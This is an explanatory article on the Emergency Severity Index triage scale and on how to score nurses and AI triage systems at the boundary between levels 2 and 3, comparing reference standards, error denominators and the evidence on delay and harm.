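# Scoring AI triage and safety classifiers at the decisive threshold instead of by overall accuracy

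## How the Emergency Severity Index separates level 2 from level 3

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency as they arrive at an emergency department. In most American hospitals, a nurse does this with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), giving each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Patients at levels 1 and 2 are unstable or at high risk of getting worse, while the nurse judges those at levels 3 to 5 to be stable. A mistake across the boundary between levels 2 and 3 (the 2/3 boundary) can leave a dangerously ill person in a waiting room, so some researchers who test nurses or AI systems at triage report performance at the boundary separately from overall accuracy. The same approach may suit other AI classifiers for which one kind of error is much worse than the other, such as a safety classifier, which judges whether a conversation with an AI system is dangerous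 enough to trigger an intervention. Whether the approach carries over depends on what the 2/3 boundary means.

Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised the ESI in 1998, when most American triage used three-level scales (emergent, urgent, non-urgent). Nurses using those scales often disagreed about the same patient. *Emergency Severity Index* (Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, 2020), the handbook to version 4, reports a comparison of the old scale and the ESI at one of the first two hospitals to adopt the ESI. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.53 for the old scale and 0.68 for the ESI. The developers created version 4 because 20% of 571 level-2 patients at five hospitals had received an immediate lifesaving intervention, and they rewrote the level 1 criteria to include such patients.

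The Emergency Nurses Association (ENA), a US professional body, acquired the index in 2019 and released version 5 in March 2023, with the stated aim of preventing misinterpretation, as ENA (2023) announced. According to ENA's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook Fifth Edition* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it. (The "ESI 3.0" that ENA (2026) advertises is an online course, not a version of the algorithm.)

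### The four decision points

The nurse works through four questions in order. The sickest patients need only the first one or two.

**Point A** is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now. If so, the patient is level 1. Lifesaving interventions include assisted ventilation, defibrillation, a blood transfusion and epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction. Diagnostic tests do not count, however urgent. For example, a patient with signs of a stroke needs a CT scan quickly, but that does not make the patient level 1. Gilboy and colleagues put level 1 at roughly 1 to 3% of all patients.

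At **point B**, the triage nurse asks whether this is a high-risk situation. Patients are assigned to level 2 if their condition could easily deteriorate or their symptoms suggest something that needs time-sensitive treatment, if they are newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or if they are in severe pain or distress, physical or psychological. ENA's examples include chest pain that may come from the heart, a fever in someone on chemotherapy, a fall of 20 feet or more, and a patient who is actively suicidal. They also include a health worker who has just had a needle stick, who may feel well but needs to start preventive treatment soon, so "high risk" covers urgency of treatment as well as instability. About 20 to 30% of patients are level 2.

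At point C, after ruling out levels 1 and 2, the nurse predicts how many different types of resource the department will use before a clinician can decide to admit, discharge or transfer the patient. A patient expected to need two or more types is level 3, one type is level 4, and none is level 5. A blood count and an electrolyte panel count as one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Crutches, oral medicines and tetanus shots do not count as resources.

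At **point D**, the nurse checks whether the patient's vital signs are high-risk. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse must consider moving the patient to a more urgent level. The limits for children vary by age. In the version 4 flow chart, reproduced in *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4* from AHRQ (the US government agency that published earlier editions), only patients who seemed likely to need many resources reached point D. The version 5 chart places the check after levels 3, 4 and 5, so it also covers patients who seemed to belong in level 4 or 5.

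Points A, B and D assess how much danger the patient is in, while point C estimates how many resources the patient will need. The 2/3 boundary therefore differs in kind from the ones below it, which depend on point C. A nurse who gives a level 4 to a patient who should have had a 3 has usually expected one type of test where the patient needed two, and the likely result is a patient in the wrong part of the department. A nurse who gives a level 3 to a true level 2 has misjudged whether that person might collapse. Gilboy and colleagues advise hospitals against auditing how many resources patients used, because nurses would then pay even more attention to counting resources, which is not the most important part of the algorithm. The line between levels 1 and 2 also concerns danger, but patients on both sides of it are supposed to get rapid care.

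An ESI level also carries no deadline. The Manchester, Canadian and Australasian triage scales specify how soon a physician should see patients at each level, but ENA sets no such times for ESI. Gilboy and colleagues leave each hospital to decide what "as soon as possible" means for level 2, though they advise trainers that a high-risk patient may be safe for up to ten minutes while staff find a bed. If a level-2 patient waits two hours, the delay may be dangerous, but it doesn't make the triage incorrect.

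### Hard cases at the boundary

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 depends little on any single number, including a pain score. ENA asks nurses to consider level 2 for anyone who rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or more, but warns that this is an "often-misinterpreted criterion". A patient with an injured limb may report pain of 10 out of 10 but have intact nerves and blood supply. The nurse should accept the rating and treat the pain with ice, elevation and, where standing orders allow, analgesics, but the patient can wait, and the level then depends on resources. A patient with renal colic (the pain of a kidney stone), a sickle cell crisis or severe cancer pain may report the same 10 but belongs in level 2. ENA distinguishes these patients because their pain comes from a systemic disruption.

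Abdominal pain is harder to triage because its causes range from trivial to fatal. ENA's example of a standard level 3 is a 22-year-old with normal vital signs who has had pain in the lower right abdomen since the morning, although the nurse should expect blood tests, intravenous fluid, a CT scan and perhaps a surgeon. Gilboy and colleagues would put a frail elderly patient with severe abdominal pain in level 2, because older people are more likely to have an obstructed bowel or internal bleeding, and more likely to die of it. Version 5 is less categorical: the choice between 2 and 3 "may depend on vital signs, patient age, and previous history". But vital signs are least informative in older patients, because age and drugs such as beta blockers can suppress the fast pulse or fever that would otherwise reveal the illness. The vital-signs check at point D therefore doesn't reliably catch a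 mistake made at point B. In a study that ENA cites, nurses under-triaged 52.1% of patients over 80 with abdominal pain, giving them a less urgent level than they should have.

Then there is the apparent level 3 with a fast pulse. ENA works through several such patients:

| Patient | Vital signs | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 34, abdominal pain, vomiting, constipation | Pulse 102, everything else normal | 3 |
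| Aged 28, abdominal pain, last period eight weeks ago | Pulse 120, breathing rate 22, blood pressure 92/50 | 2 |
| Aged 72, chronic lung disease, infected cat bite | Pulse 105, breathing rate 24, oxygen saturation 91% (her usual) | 2 |

All three patients have heart rates above the limit of 100 beats a minute. The first stays at level 3 because the excess is tiny and nothing else is wrong. The second may be bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. The third patient's lung disease could explain every abnormal reading, but ENA advises the nurse not to assume that it does, because the patient takes steroids, which blunt the immune response, and the bite could be causing sepsis.

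These answers are sensible, but nurses can't reach them by applying the rules mechanically. ENA's summary of the same chapter recommends moving a patient from level 3 to level 2 if the vital signs stay out of range, which, read literally, would move the 34-year-old to level 2 too. ENA also lists a possible ectopic pregnancy in a stable patient as a high-risk situation, so a nurse who thought of it at point B would never have considered the 28-year-old a level 3. Two careful nurses could disagree about the 34-year-old, and could assign the 28-year-old to level 2 at different decision points. In a study ENA cites, nurses' accuracy at point B was only about 43%.

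### Why version 5 dropped "should not wait"

In version 4, the question at point B was whether the patient should not wait. Gilboy and colleagues suggested that it could also be phrased as whether you would give the patient your last open bed. Neither question appears in the version 5 algorithm.

ENA says it removed the phrase "should not wait" because nurses in full departments tended to assign levels according to the beds available instead of the patient's condition. If every level-2 patient "should not wait" and six of them will have to, a nurse may be tempted to call some of them level 3. Gilboy and colleagues had already warned against this but kept the wording that led to it. ENA still holds that level-2 patients should not wait, but it wants nurses to judge the patient's risk without also having to judge the department's capacity. It also describes pressure from colleagues to downgrade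 patients in crowded conditions as dangerous and "not uncommon".

HealthStream's *Understanding ENA's Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition* (2023), a summary of a webinar with one of the handbook's contributors, describes this as a change of wording and not of the algorithm. The wording still matters a good deal for scoring triage. If the right level depends on free beds, the same patient can correctly be a level 2 when beds are free and a level 3 when they aren't, so a score at the boundary partly measures how full the hospital was.

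### Counting right and wrong answers

To score a boundary, an evaluator merges the five levels into two groups, one on each side of it, and compares the group the nurse or AI system chose for each patient with the correct group. Suppose 200 patients arrive and 50 of them belong in level 1 or 2. These numbers are invented, but the proportion is realistic for an American emergency department.

| | Placed in level 1 or 2 | Placed in levels 3 to 5 | Total |
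|---|---|---|---|
| Truly level 1 or 2 | 40 | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Truly levels 3 to 5 | 15 (false alarms) | 135 | 150 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly urgent patients whom the nurse places on the urgent side, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of truly less urgent patients whom the nurse places on the less urgent side, here 135 of 150, or 90%. *Prevalence* is the share of all patients who are truly urgent, here 50 of 200, or 25%.

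Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how common urgent patients are. The share of patients on the urgent side who belong there does. In the example, it is 40 of 55, or about 73%. If prevalence falls to 5% while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, 10 of 200 patients are urgent, and the nurse finds 8 of them. The nurse also raises 19 false alarms among the other 190. The urgent side then holds 27 patients, and only 8 of them, about 30%, belong there.

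Gilboy and colleagues describe a study of 782 patients over 65 that tested how well the ESI identified those who needed a lifesaving intervention, the question at point A. Specificity was 99% and sensitivity was 42%. Triage almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed more than half of the patients who needed a lifesaving intervention.

A miss at the 2/3 boundary is always under-triage, but not all under-triage crosses that boundary. A patient who gets a 4 instead of a 3 is under-triaged but still on the correct side. Over-triage, which means assigning a level more urgent than the right one, can also stay on one side of the boundary. A patient who should get a 5 but gets a 3 is over-triaged, and the table above counts that patient as correct.

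### Who does the scoring

The ESI is a procedure for sorting patients that defines the division between levels 2 and 3. It includes no rule for grading the nurses who use it or for weighting some errors more heavily than others, so evaluators add a separate score.

The fourth edition of ENA's guidance sets no separate accuracy target for the boundary between levels 2 and 3. In its chapter on evaluation, which the fifth edition lacks, Gilboy and colleagues tell each department to choose its own target for the share of patients who get the correct level. Departments often choose 90%, but one that tells its nurses to err towards over-triage when in doubt might settle for 80%, because some needlessly urgent levels are better than an adverse event in the waiting room. Such a department accepts more errors overall in the hope of fewer dangerous ones, but doesn't state how many extra errors it would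 accept to prevent one dangerous one. The chapter also suggests under- and over-triage as safety indicators, for a triage expert to review from the nurses' notes, but it counts them across all five levels. ENA's more recent position statement, *Triage Qualifications and Competency* (Proehl, 2025), calls for continuing checks on the accuracy of triage decisions but gives no numerical standard.

The exam in the ESI course that accompanied version 5 is the one partial exception. According to HealthStream, nurses must answer every level 1 and level 2 question correctly to pass. In the table's terms, this requires slightly more than perfect sensitivity, because a nurse who mistakes a level 1 case for a level 2 also fails. HealthStream mentions no similar requirement for levels 3 to 5. The rule applies to written exam cases, but ENA sets no equivalent for nurses' decisions about real patients.

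## What counts as the right triage level

To count misses at the 2/3 boundary, an evaluator has to know which patients belonged on the urgent side. No test measures a patient's ESI level, so researchers choose a *reference standard* to treat as the right answer. They have used the answer key to written cases, the consensus of a clinician panel, the treating physician's opinion, the level the triage nurse recorded, and the treatment the patient later needed. Across such studies, nurses placed from 37% to about 85% of urgent patients on the urgent side, and part of that range probably comes from differences in the standards rather than in the nurses.

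### Written cases

The ESI handbooks have included practice cases with published answers. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues gave 30 of these cases, translated into German, to 69 triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals (*Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 2015). The nurses matched the answer key 59.6% of the time, and about two thirds of their errors were under-triage. Mistry, Stewart De Ramirez and colleagues tested 87 nurses in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and the United States on standard cases, and their accuracy was 59.2% (*Accuracy and Reliability of Emergency Department Triage Using the Emergency Severity Index*, 2018). Both groups did worst on the urgent cases. In Switzerland, half of the answers to level 2 cases were too low, which put the patient on the wrong side of the 2/3 boundary. In the three-country study, accuracy was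 44.1% on high-acuity cases and 76.4% on medium-acuity ones.

Written cases are good for comparing nurses, because everyone triages the same patients without the distractions of a crowded waiting room. But 59% is a poor estimate of how often nurses are right at work. In large sets of records from American and Brazilian hospitals, nurses gave level 1 to fewer than 1% of patients, but six of the 30 Swiss cases were level 1 and another six level 2. With a more realistic mix (18% of patients in level 2, 49% in level 3, 31% in level 4 and very few in levels 1 and 5), the same accuracy at each level would give an overall score of about 67%. Jordi and colleagues also point out that experts who rechecked real triage decisions agreed with 77 to 94% of them.

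The answer key may also be at fault. Only one of the 69 nurses gave the official answer for a level 1 case in which a patient with chronic lung disease had a fever and was short of breath. Jordi and colleagues thought this case and another were ambiguous because the descriptions didn't make clear whether the patient needed a lifesaving intervention *immediately*. A third case became misleading in translation, because the phrase for the colour of a bleeding patient's stool describes a normal stool in German.

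The nurses agreed with one another fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 on the same scale as kappa. Jordi and colleagues suggest that similar training may have led the nurses to the same mistakes, or that the cases were badly written. Another explanation is that, on an ordered scale like the ESI, alpha gives partial credit for near misses, so nurses who often differ by one level can still score well.

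### A blinded panel: the KATE gold set

An evaluator can use real patients instead and ask experts to triage them again on paper. The best-documented example comes from KATE, a machine-learning model that predicts a patient's ESI level from the information available at triage. Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning*, built a *gold set*, a set of cases whose right level experts have fixed and which the developers keep for testing. They proceeded as follows:

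1. They drew 800 records at random from 147,052 usable visits to two US hospitals and hid the level that the triage nurse had assigned.
2. Three clinicians with ESI training each assigned a level independently, using only the information from triage.
3. If all three agreed, their level became the right answer.
4. If they disagreed, they discussed the case and checked it against the ESI handbook. They then either settled on a level or removed the record.
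5. They removed 71 records and kept 729, which the developers left out of KATE's training.

One strength of this design is its random sample, which has the ordinary mix of patients. Another is that neither the nurse's answer nor the patient's later course could influence the clinicians. The panel rated the patients as more urgent than the nurses had, putting 150 of the 729 (20.6%) in level 1 or 2, compared with the nurses' 89 (12.2%).

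Hospital admissions offer a rough check on whether the nurses or the panel were right. Hospitals admitted 38% of the patients whom nurses had placed in level 1 or 2, and 37% of the much larger group that the panel placed there. If the panel had simply used a lower threshold, its extra patients would likely have been less ill, and the share admitted would have fallen. The similar shares suggest that the nurses had overlooked patients about as ill as the ones they caught. However, the numbers are small (31 and 53 admissions), and admission is only a loose sign of urgency.

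The gold set also has weaknesses, of which the removed records are a fairly minor one. The clinicians dropped 52 records because the notes were incomplete, contradictory or impossible, and 19 because they could not reach consensus. Those 19 are presumably among the hardest cases, and a triage nurse would still have to assign each of them a level. But even if all 19 belonged in level 2, they would only raise the number of level 2 patients from 145 to 164.

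The size of the gold set matters more. It contains five level 1 patients, too few to measure how well anyone recognises the sickest patients, because a single error moves a score at that level by 20 percentage points. It contains 145 level 2 patients, so a score of 80% at that level has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. Only 14 of those 145 were children.

The panel also had only what the nurses wrote down. ENA teaches that a patient's appearance, breathing, pulse and skin may be all a nurse needs to identify someone who requires immediate help. The nurses at the desk could observe these directly, so some of their apparent errors may have been sound judgements that were poorly documented.

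### How far the experts agreed with each other

Ivanov and colleagues also report how often each clinician's first answer, before any discussion, matched the panel's final one:

| Consensus level | Patients | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 145 | 76.6% | 77.9% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 277 | 83.0% | 84.5% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 210 | 81.0% | 79.5% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 92 | 56.5% | 46.7% | 49.4% |
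| All levels | 729 | 77.6% | 76.8% | 71.5% |

At level 2, all of these disagreements were in the dangerous direction. None of the three clinicians gave level 1 to a patient whom the panel finally put in level 2, so each had initially placed nearly a quarter of those patients in level 3 or a less urgent level. The clinicians were trained and had no queue of patients waiting. The figures probably still overstate their accuracy, since each clinician helped form the consensus, and an outside expert might match it less often.

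A classifier that gets about 77% of the level 2 cases in the gold set right does as well as a single expert on the panel that wrote the answers. One that got 95% would not necessarily be better at triage than those experts, because it might just be very good at predicting how this panel's discussions end.

That possibility applies to KATE because the study's clinical team also corrected its training data. The developers compared KATE's predictions with the nurses' levels, selected records where the two disagreed, and had one or more of the clinicians review 19,652 of them. The clinicians changed 59% of the levels. They moved 5,563 records from the less urgent side of the 2/3 boundary to the urgent side and only 614 the other way. Training on the corrected labels raised KATE's accuracy on the gold set's level 2 cases from 68.3% to 80%.

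KATE wasn't trained on any gold-set records, but it was trained on the judgement of the clinicians who graded them. If those clinicians apply the ESI correctly, KATE learned to do the same, but if they have habits of their own, such as a readiness to call older patients high-risk, KATE learned those too and was marked correct for repeating them. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right. A second panel that took no part in the relabelling could distinguish them by grading fresh records from other hospitals.

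Mednition, which makes KATE, funded and ran the study and has filed a provisional patent on the work. All but one of the authors were its employees or contractors. Two authors, Lisa Wolf of ENA and Deena Brecher of Mednition, later contributed to ENA's fifth-edition handbook. (ENA first credited Brecher as a reviewer and changed this in May 2023, according to its *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025).) Their work on the handbook did not affect the gold set, because the panel settled its disagreements with the version 4 handbook, which other people wrote. But ENA's figure of about 43% for nurses' accuracy at point B comes from the KATE study, so the handbook is not independent confirmation of it.

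### The physician's opinion and the nurse's own label

At a large hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, physicians enter their own ESI level at the end of every visit, when they know which tests the patient had and what the outcome was. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, compared these levels with the triage nurses' levels for 96,071 adult visits. They merged the scale into three tiers (levels 1 and 2, level 3, and levels 4 and 5), reasoning that confusing a 4 with a 5 hardly changes a patient's care. Nurse and physician chose different tiers in 17% of visits.

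This standard makes it easy to label many cases, and the physician has examined the patient. It also favors nurses, because the physician had probably seen the nurse's level, which guided the patient's care, and agreeing is easier than entering a different one. Hinson and colleagues defend the standard by showing that patients the physicians judged under-triaged had more admissions and critical outcomes than correctly triaged patients in the same tier. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the physicians knew about many of those outcomes when they chose the level.

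Physicians and nurses do not always assign the same triage level. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which compared two chatbots with nurses on 1,505 children, also used a physician's assessment as the gold standard. The physician placed 129 children in level 2. The nurses had placed 48 of them in level 2, 62 in level 3 and 19 in level 4.

Other researchers treat the triage nurse's recorded level as correct, without a second opinion. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026) does this for emergency visits in MIMIC-IV, a large public database of hospital records. The paper mainly tests whether language models rank patients consistently, which doesn't require a right answer, so the choice does little harm there, but it would do a lot in a test of accuracy. The nurses in the KATE study matched the panel on 59.8% of the gold set. A system that agreed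 with the panel on every patient in that set would therefore score only 59.8% against the nurses' labels. Every nurse error it corrected would count against it, so nurse labels can show that a system imitates nurses but not that it improves on them.

### What happened to the patient

The remaining option is to ignore opinions about the level and look at what care the patient needed. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) did this for 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. All the hospitals belong to Kaiser Permanente, a health system that also insures most of the patients, so the researchers had unusually complete records.

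Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first defined mistakes in terms a computer could look up. They used a modified Delphi process, in which experts settle on definitions over repeated rounds, to sort treatments by how critical they are. The top group contained lifesaving interventions within an hour of arrival, such as intubation, a transfusion or admission to intensive care. The next group contained the same interventions given later, along with certain emergency drugs and breathing support by mask. In the table, "critical" covers both groups and "immediate" covers only the top one.

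| Level the nurse gave | Under-triage if the patient | Over-triage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | used fewer than two types of resource and had no critical intervention |
| 2 | had an immediate intervention | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | had any critical intervention | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | used two or more types of resource, needed admission, or had any listed intervention | used no resources |
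| 5 | used any resource, needed admission, or had any listed intervention | – |

The team revised the definitions against more than 400 charts. Pairs of team members then reviewed 200 more without seeing the computer's verdicts, and their verdicts matched the computer's on 96%. That is reassuring about the definitions overall but not about under-triage, because under-triage affected 3.3% of visits and a sample of 200 charts would contain only six or seven cases. The reviewers had also written the definitions.

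By these definitions, nurses mis-triaged 32.2% of patients, with 3.3% under-triaged and 28.9% over-triaged. Many of the errors were slight. Sax and colleagues counted 57,794 cases of "meaningful" under-triage, about a third of all under-triaged cases. Most of these were probably patients in levels 3 and 4 who had a critical intervention. The cases included a stroke patient in level 4 who needed clot-dissolving treatment and a patient in level 3 with septic shock who needed a ventilator. Rates of under-triage varied threefold between hospitals.

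The researchers also scored the boundary between levels 2 and 3 directly. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who had a critical intervention (the sensitivity), and levels 3 to 5 to 83.4% of those who had none (the specificity). Sensitivity was 85.9% for the sickest patients, those who had an immediate intervention, although more of them were in level 2 than in level 1.

The specificity figure counts some correct level 2 decisions as false alarms. Suppose a patient with chest pain has an ECG, a blood test and an X-ray, all normal, and goes home. By the definitions in the table, levels 2 and 3 are both correct for this patient. But the specificity calculation treats level 2 as a false alarm because the patient had no critical intervention. Possible cardiac chest pain is one of ENA's examples of level 2, so a nurse who follows the handbook lowers the specificity figure.

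Such patients are common. The published rates imply that only about 3% of the Californian patients had a critical intervention, while the KATE panel put about 21% of its patients in level 1 or 2. The hospitals differ, but hardly by enough to explain a sevenfold gap. The panel was identifying patients in danger, whereas the Californian figure includes only those who went on to have a critical intervention.

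The share of urgent patients whom nurses placed in level 1 or 2 varies accordingly:

| Study | What made a patient urgent | Placed in level 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* | A physician's assessment | 37% |
| Ivanov and colleagues | A panel's reading of the triage notes | 42% (level 2 only) |
| Jordi and colleagues | The answer key to a written case | 50% (level 2 only) |
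| Sax and colleagues | A critical intervention | 66% |
| Hinson and colleagues | The treating physician's level after the visit | At most 85% |

The Brazilian figure is an upper limit because Hinson and colleagues do not report how many of the patients under-triaged to level 4 or 5 belonged in level 1 or 2. The table can't isolate the effect of the standard because the nurses and patients also differ from row to row. Still, it gives a good reason not to compare an AI system's score in one study with the nurses' score in another.

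### Hindsight

A level 2 is a judgement about risk on arrival. A patient with a one in ten chance of collapsing is high-risk whether or not they collapse. If a nurse correctly gives level 2 to ten such patients, a standard based only on who collapses will count, on average, one success and nine false alarms.

In Relias Media's *Determining the Reliability of a Triage Tool in Med/Mal Litigation*, Alexander Rosenau, one of the ESI's developers, argues that two patients can have different outcomes without either triage decision being wrong. In his hypothetical example, both patients correctly receive the same ESI level. A scan then shows that one has ischaemic bowel disease, in which the gut loses its blood supply, and that patient needs surgery the same day and a bed in intensive care.

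The same problem can turn a reasonable level 3 into a miss, because some patients arrive stable and then deteriorate in ways nobody could have foreseen. Sax and colleagues recorded when each intervention happened, but they accept that this can't fully account for unexpected deterioration. Their comparison of actual with ideal levels also assumes that the nurse knew the patient's needs in advance. Their 65.9% therefore reflects both errors of judgement and bad luck, in unknown proportions.

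Judging triage by outcome can also miss a true emergency. A patient unconscious from hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar) is a level 1, but a dextrose injection may wake the patient within minutes, and the patient may then go home. ENA gives this example along with overdose, alcohol intoxication and anaphylaxis, and tells nurses that the likelihood of discharge has no bearing on the level. A standard based on deaths or intensive care would count all of these patients as false alarms. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) names short-term death and admission to intensive care as the reference standards in common use.

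The Californian definitions avoid that mistake by counting dextrose itself as a critical intervention, but a patient's need for dextrose doesn't always clearly show that the nurse chose the wrong level. Dextrose was the most common emergency drug among level 3 patients who should have been level 2 by these definitions, with 11,984 cases, and more than half of these patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, which lower blood sugar. Some may have arrived with low blood sugar that the nurse failed to suspect. Others may have arrived with normal blood sugar and become hypoglycaemic during a long wait without food. Sax and colleagues suggest that a level 2 might have led to earlier glucose checks and meals, which would have helped both groups, but only the first group was clearly mistriaged under the ESI's own rules.

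Triage can also influence the outcome used to judge it. Hinson and colleagues cite evidence that a patient's triage level affects how many tests physicians order and whether they admit the patient. If a nurse needlessly assigns level 2, the physician may order a second test because of it, which makes the level look right. Prompt treatment can also make a correct level look too urgent, because a level 2 patient who gets antibiotics early may never need intensive care.

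Outcomes are still valuable because a unanimous panel can be wrong. If the experts all tend to underestimate illness in the very old, for example, only patient outcomes will reveal it. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 stays at one American hospital and found that patients aged 80 and over died or went to intensive care about twice as often as younger adults with the same ESI levels. No single case in those data proves that a nurse erred, but a gap that large across so many patients can't be due to chance.

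Each approach can be used to check the other. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* recently tested an AI triage system against a consensus of expert nurses, its main standard, and against severity tiers based on what later happened to the patients. The system also did better than the initial nurse triage on the outcome-based tiers, finding more of the patients with severe courses at a similar specificity. That is more persuasive than success against either standard alone, although few patients had the most severe outcomes.

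There is much less evidence about version 5, the current version of the ESI. Sax and colleagues studied visits that ended more than two years before version 5 came out, and they warn against applying their results to it. Nguyen's study appeared in November 2026, but its data run only from 2011 to 2019. It will take newer records to find out whether dropping "should not wait" has led nurses to recognise more level 2 patients.

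## Why under-triage is treated as a separate safety failure

A reference standard lets an evaluator sort triage errors by direction. If *r* is the reference level and *a* is the assigned level, under-triage means *a* > *r* and over-triage means *a* < *r*. Under-triage crosses the 2/3 boundary only when *r* is 1 or 2 and *a* is 3, 4 or 5.

Triage errors of the same size can differ in how dangerous they are. Giving a 2 to a true level 1, a 3 to a true level 2 and a 4 to a true level 3 are all one-level errors, but only the second puts a high-risk patient among those who can wait. In the Californian records that Sax and colleagues analysed, nurses under-triaged 60.9% of the patients who had an immediate lifesaving intervention. They placed 46.8% of these patients in level 2 and 14.1% in levels 3 to 5, so about three quarters of the under-triaged patients were still classed as urgent.

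Some evaluators narrow the definition further and count only errors that could cause harm. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the reviewers suggest that this narrower definition may explain the lowest rate. In another study in the review, the tool under-triaged 14 of 126 users, none of whom had life-threatening symptoms.

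### A share of which patients?

The rate also depends on what the evaluator divides by. The invented department in the first section had 200 patients, with 10 misses and 15 false alarms at the boundary. Each error has three possible denominators:

| Divide by | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 patients | 5% | 7.5% |
| Patients truly on the side where the error can happen (50 urgent, 150 less urgent) | 20% | 10% |
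| Patients the nurse placed on the wrong side or rightly on the same side (145 in levels 3 to 5, 55 in levels 1 and 2) | 6.9% | 27% |

Misses look like the bigger problem in the middle row, and false alarms do in the other two. The middle row gives the chance that triage will miss a given high-risk patient, which is 100% minus the sensitivity.

Rates from real data depend just as much on the denominator. Sax and colleagues report under-triage in 3.3% of all visits, and the cases they call meaningful make up about 1.1% of visits. Yet nurses placed 34.1% of the patients who had a critical intervention in levels 3 to 5. A hospital with these figures could truthfully report either that triage goes dangerously wrong in about 1% of visits or that it misses about a third of critical patients.

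*The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization* (van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues, 2025) compared three triage systems across 696,518 Dutch emergency visits. Its abstract gives mortality in the least urgent group as 0.8% under the ESI, 6.3% under the Manchester system and 12.4% under a Dutch one. These figures are probably each group's share of all hospital deaths, since the tables on tests and treatments also give each urgency level's share of a total. If 12.4% were a death rate, about 7,800 of the 63,039 "not urgent" patients in the Dutch system would have died, which is hard to believe. The 0.8% is still reassuring about ESI levels 4 and 5, which the researchers merged, but it doesn't test the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Nurses at the one hospital that used the ESI put 68.7% of patients in level 3, and any high-risk patients they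 missed were most likely there.

### The argument for keeping the errors apart

The case for reporting under-triage at the boundary on its own runs roughly as follows:

1. A high-risk patient in level 3 waits longer for care and may deteriorate without anyone noticing.
2. Some of the harm done during that wait is irreversible.
3. A false alarm mostly costs staff time and a bed, and the department gets both back.
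4. So an evaluator should not let a fall in false alarms cancel out a rise in misses, as adding the two together would.

The conclusion depends on a miss typically being much worse than a false alarm, but false alarms need not be harmless. It also leaves open how many false alarms a department should accept to prevent one miss.

### Delay

The best direct evidence on waiting comes from the same 21 Californian hospitals. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 adults with subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) or STEMI (a heart attack with a distinctive ECG). They used their earlier definitions of mistriage to compare under-triaged with correctly triaged patients, adjusting for age, vital signs, symptoms and other differences.

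| Diagnosis | Minutes from arrival until | Under-triaged | Correctly triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | Order for a head CT | 15.2 | 12.8 |
| | Order for a blood-pressure drug | 118.3 | 85.0 |
| | Departure for further care | 150.3 | 142.6 |
| Aortic dissection | Order for a chest CT | 46.1 | 37.2 |
| | Order for a beta blocker | 48.3 | 30.7 |
| | Departure for further care | 359 | 295 |
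| STEMI | Order for an ECG | Under 5 | Under 5 |

The delays for aortic dissection matter most. Earlier studies put mortality in dissections near the heart at 0.5 to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin, and under-triaged patients left for definitive care 64 minutes later. If that rate applied to the whole delay, it would cause about one extra death for every 50 to 200 such patients. This is a rough estimate, because not every dissection is near the heart and some patients had already received drugs. The evidence is weaker for subarachnoid haemorrhage. The researchers doubt that ordering a scan 2.4 minutes later matters clinically, and doctors disagree about how much lowering blood pressure helps.

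Heart attacks are the exception. Nurses gave level 3 or a less urgent level to 16.1% of the STEMI patients, but those patients had their ECG about as fast as everyone else. All 21 hospitals have a protocol under which the triage nurse gets a rapid ECG for anyone who might be having a heart attack, whatever their level. A miss at the boundary does much less harm if a quick test identifies the patient anyway, and neither of the other two conditions has such a test.

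These average delays may understate the delay for patients who crossed the boundary from level 2 into levels 3 to 5. Only 1,236 patients were in those lower-priority levels, while 2,175 met the definitions of under-triage, so at least 43% of the under-triaged patients were in level 2. But the delays may also overstate the effect of under-triage itself. Fewer than half of the patients with a dissection arrived with chest pain, and fewer than half of those with a haemorrhage had a headache. The vague symptoms that lead a nurse to choose level 3 could also lead a physician to order the scan later, even for a patient in level 2. Adjusting for the main symptom removes only part of that problem.

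### Intensive care and death

The Californian researchers did not measure whether the delays harmed anyone, so the evidence on death comes mainly from trauma care. In *Right patient to the right place*, a study of triage by ambulance crews, 20% of under-triaged patients died in hospital, compared with 13% of correctly triaged patients matched for demographics and severity of injury. Under-triaged patients spent a somewhat larger share of their stay in intensive care, but that difference could be chance, and time on a ventilator did not clearly differ.

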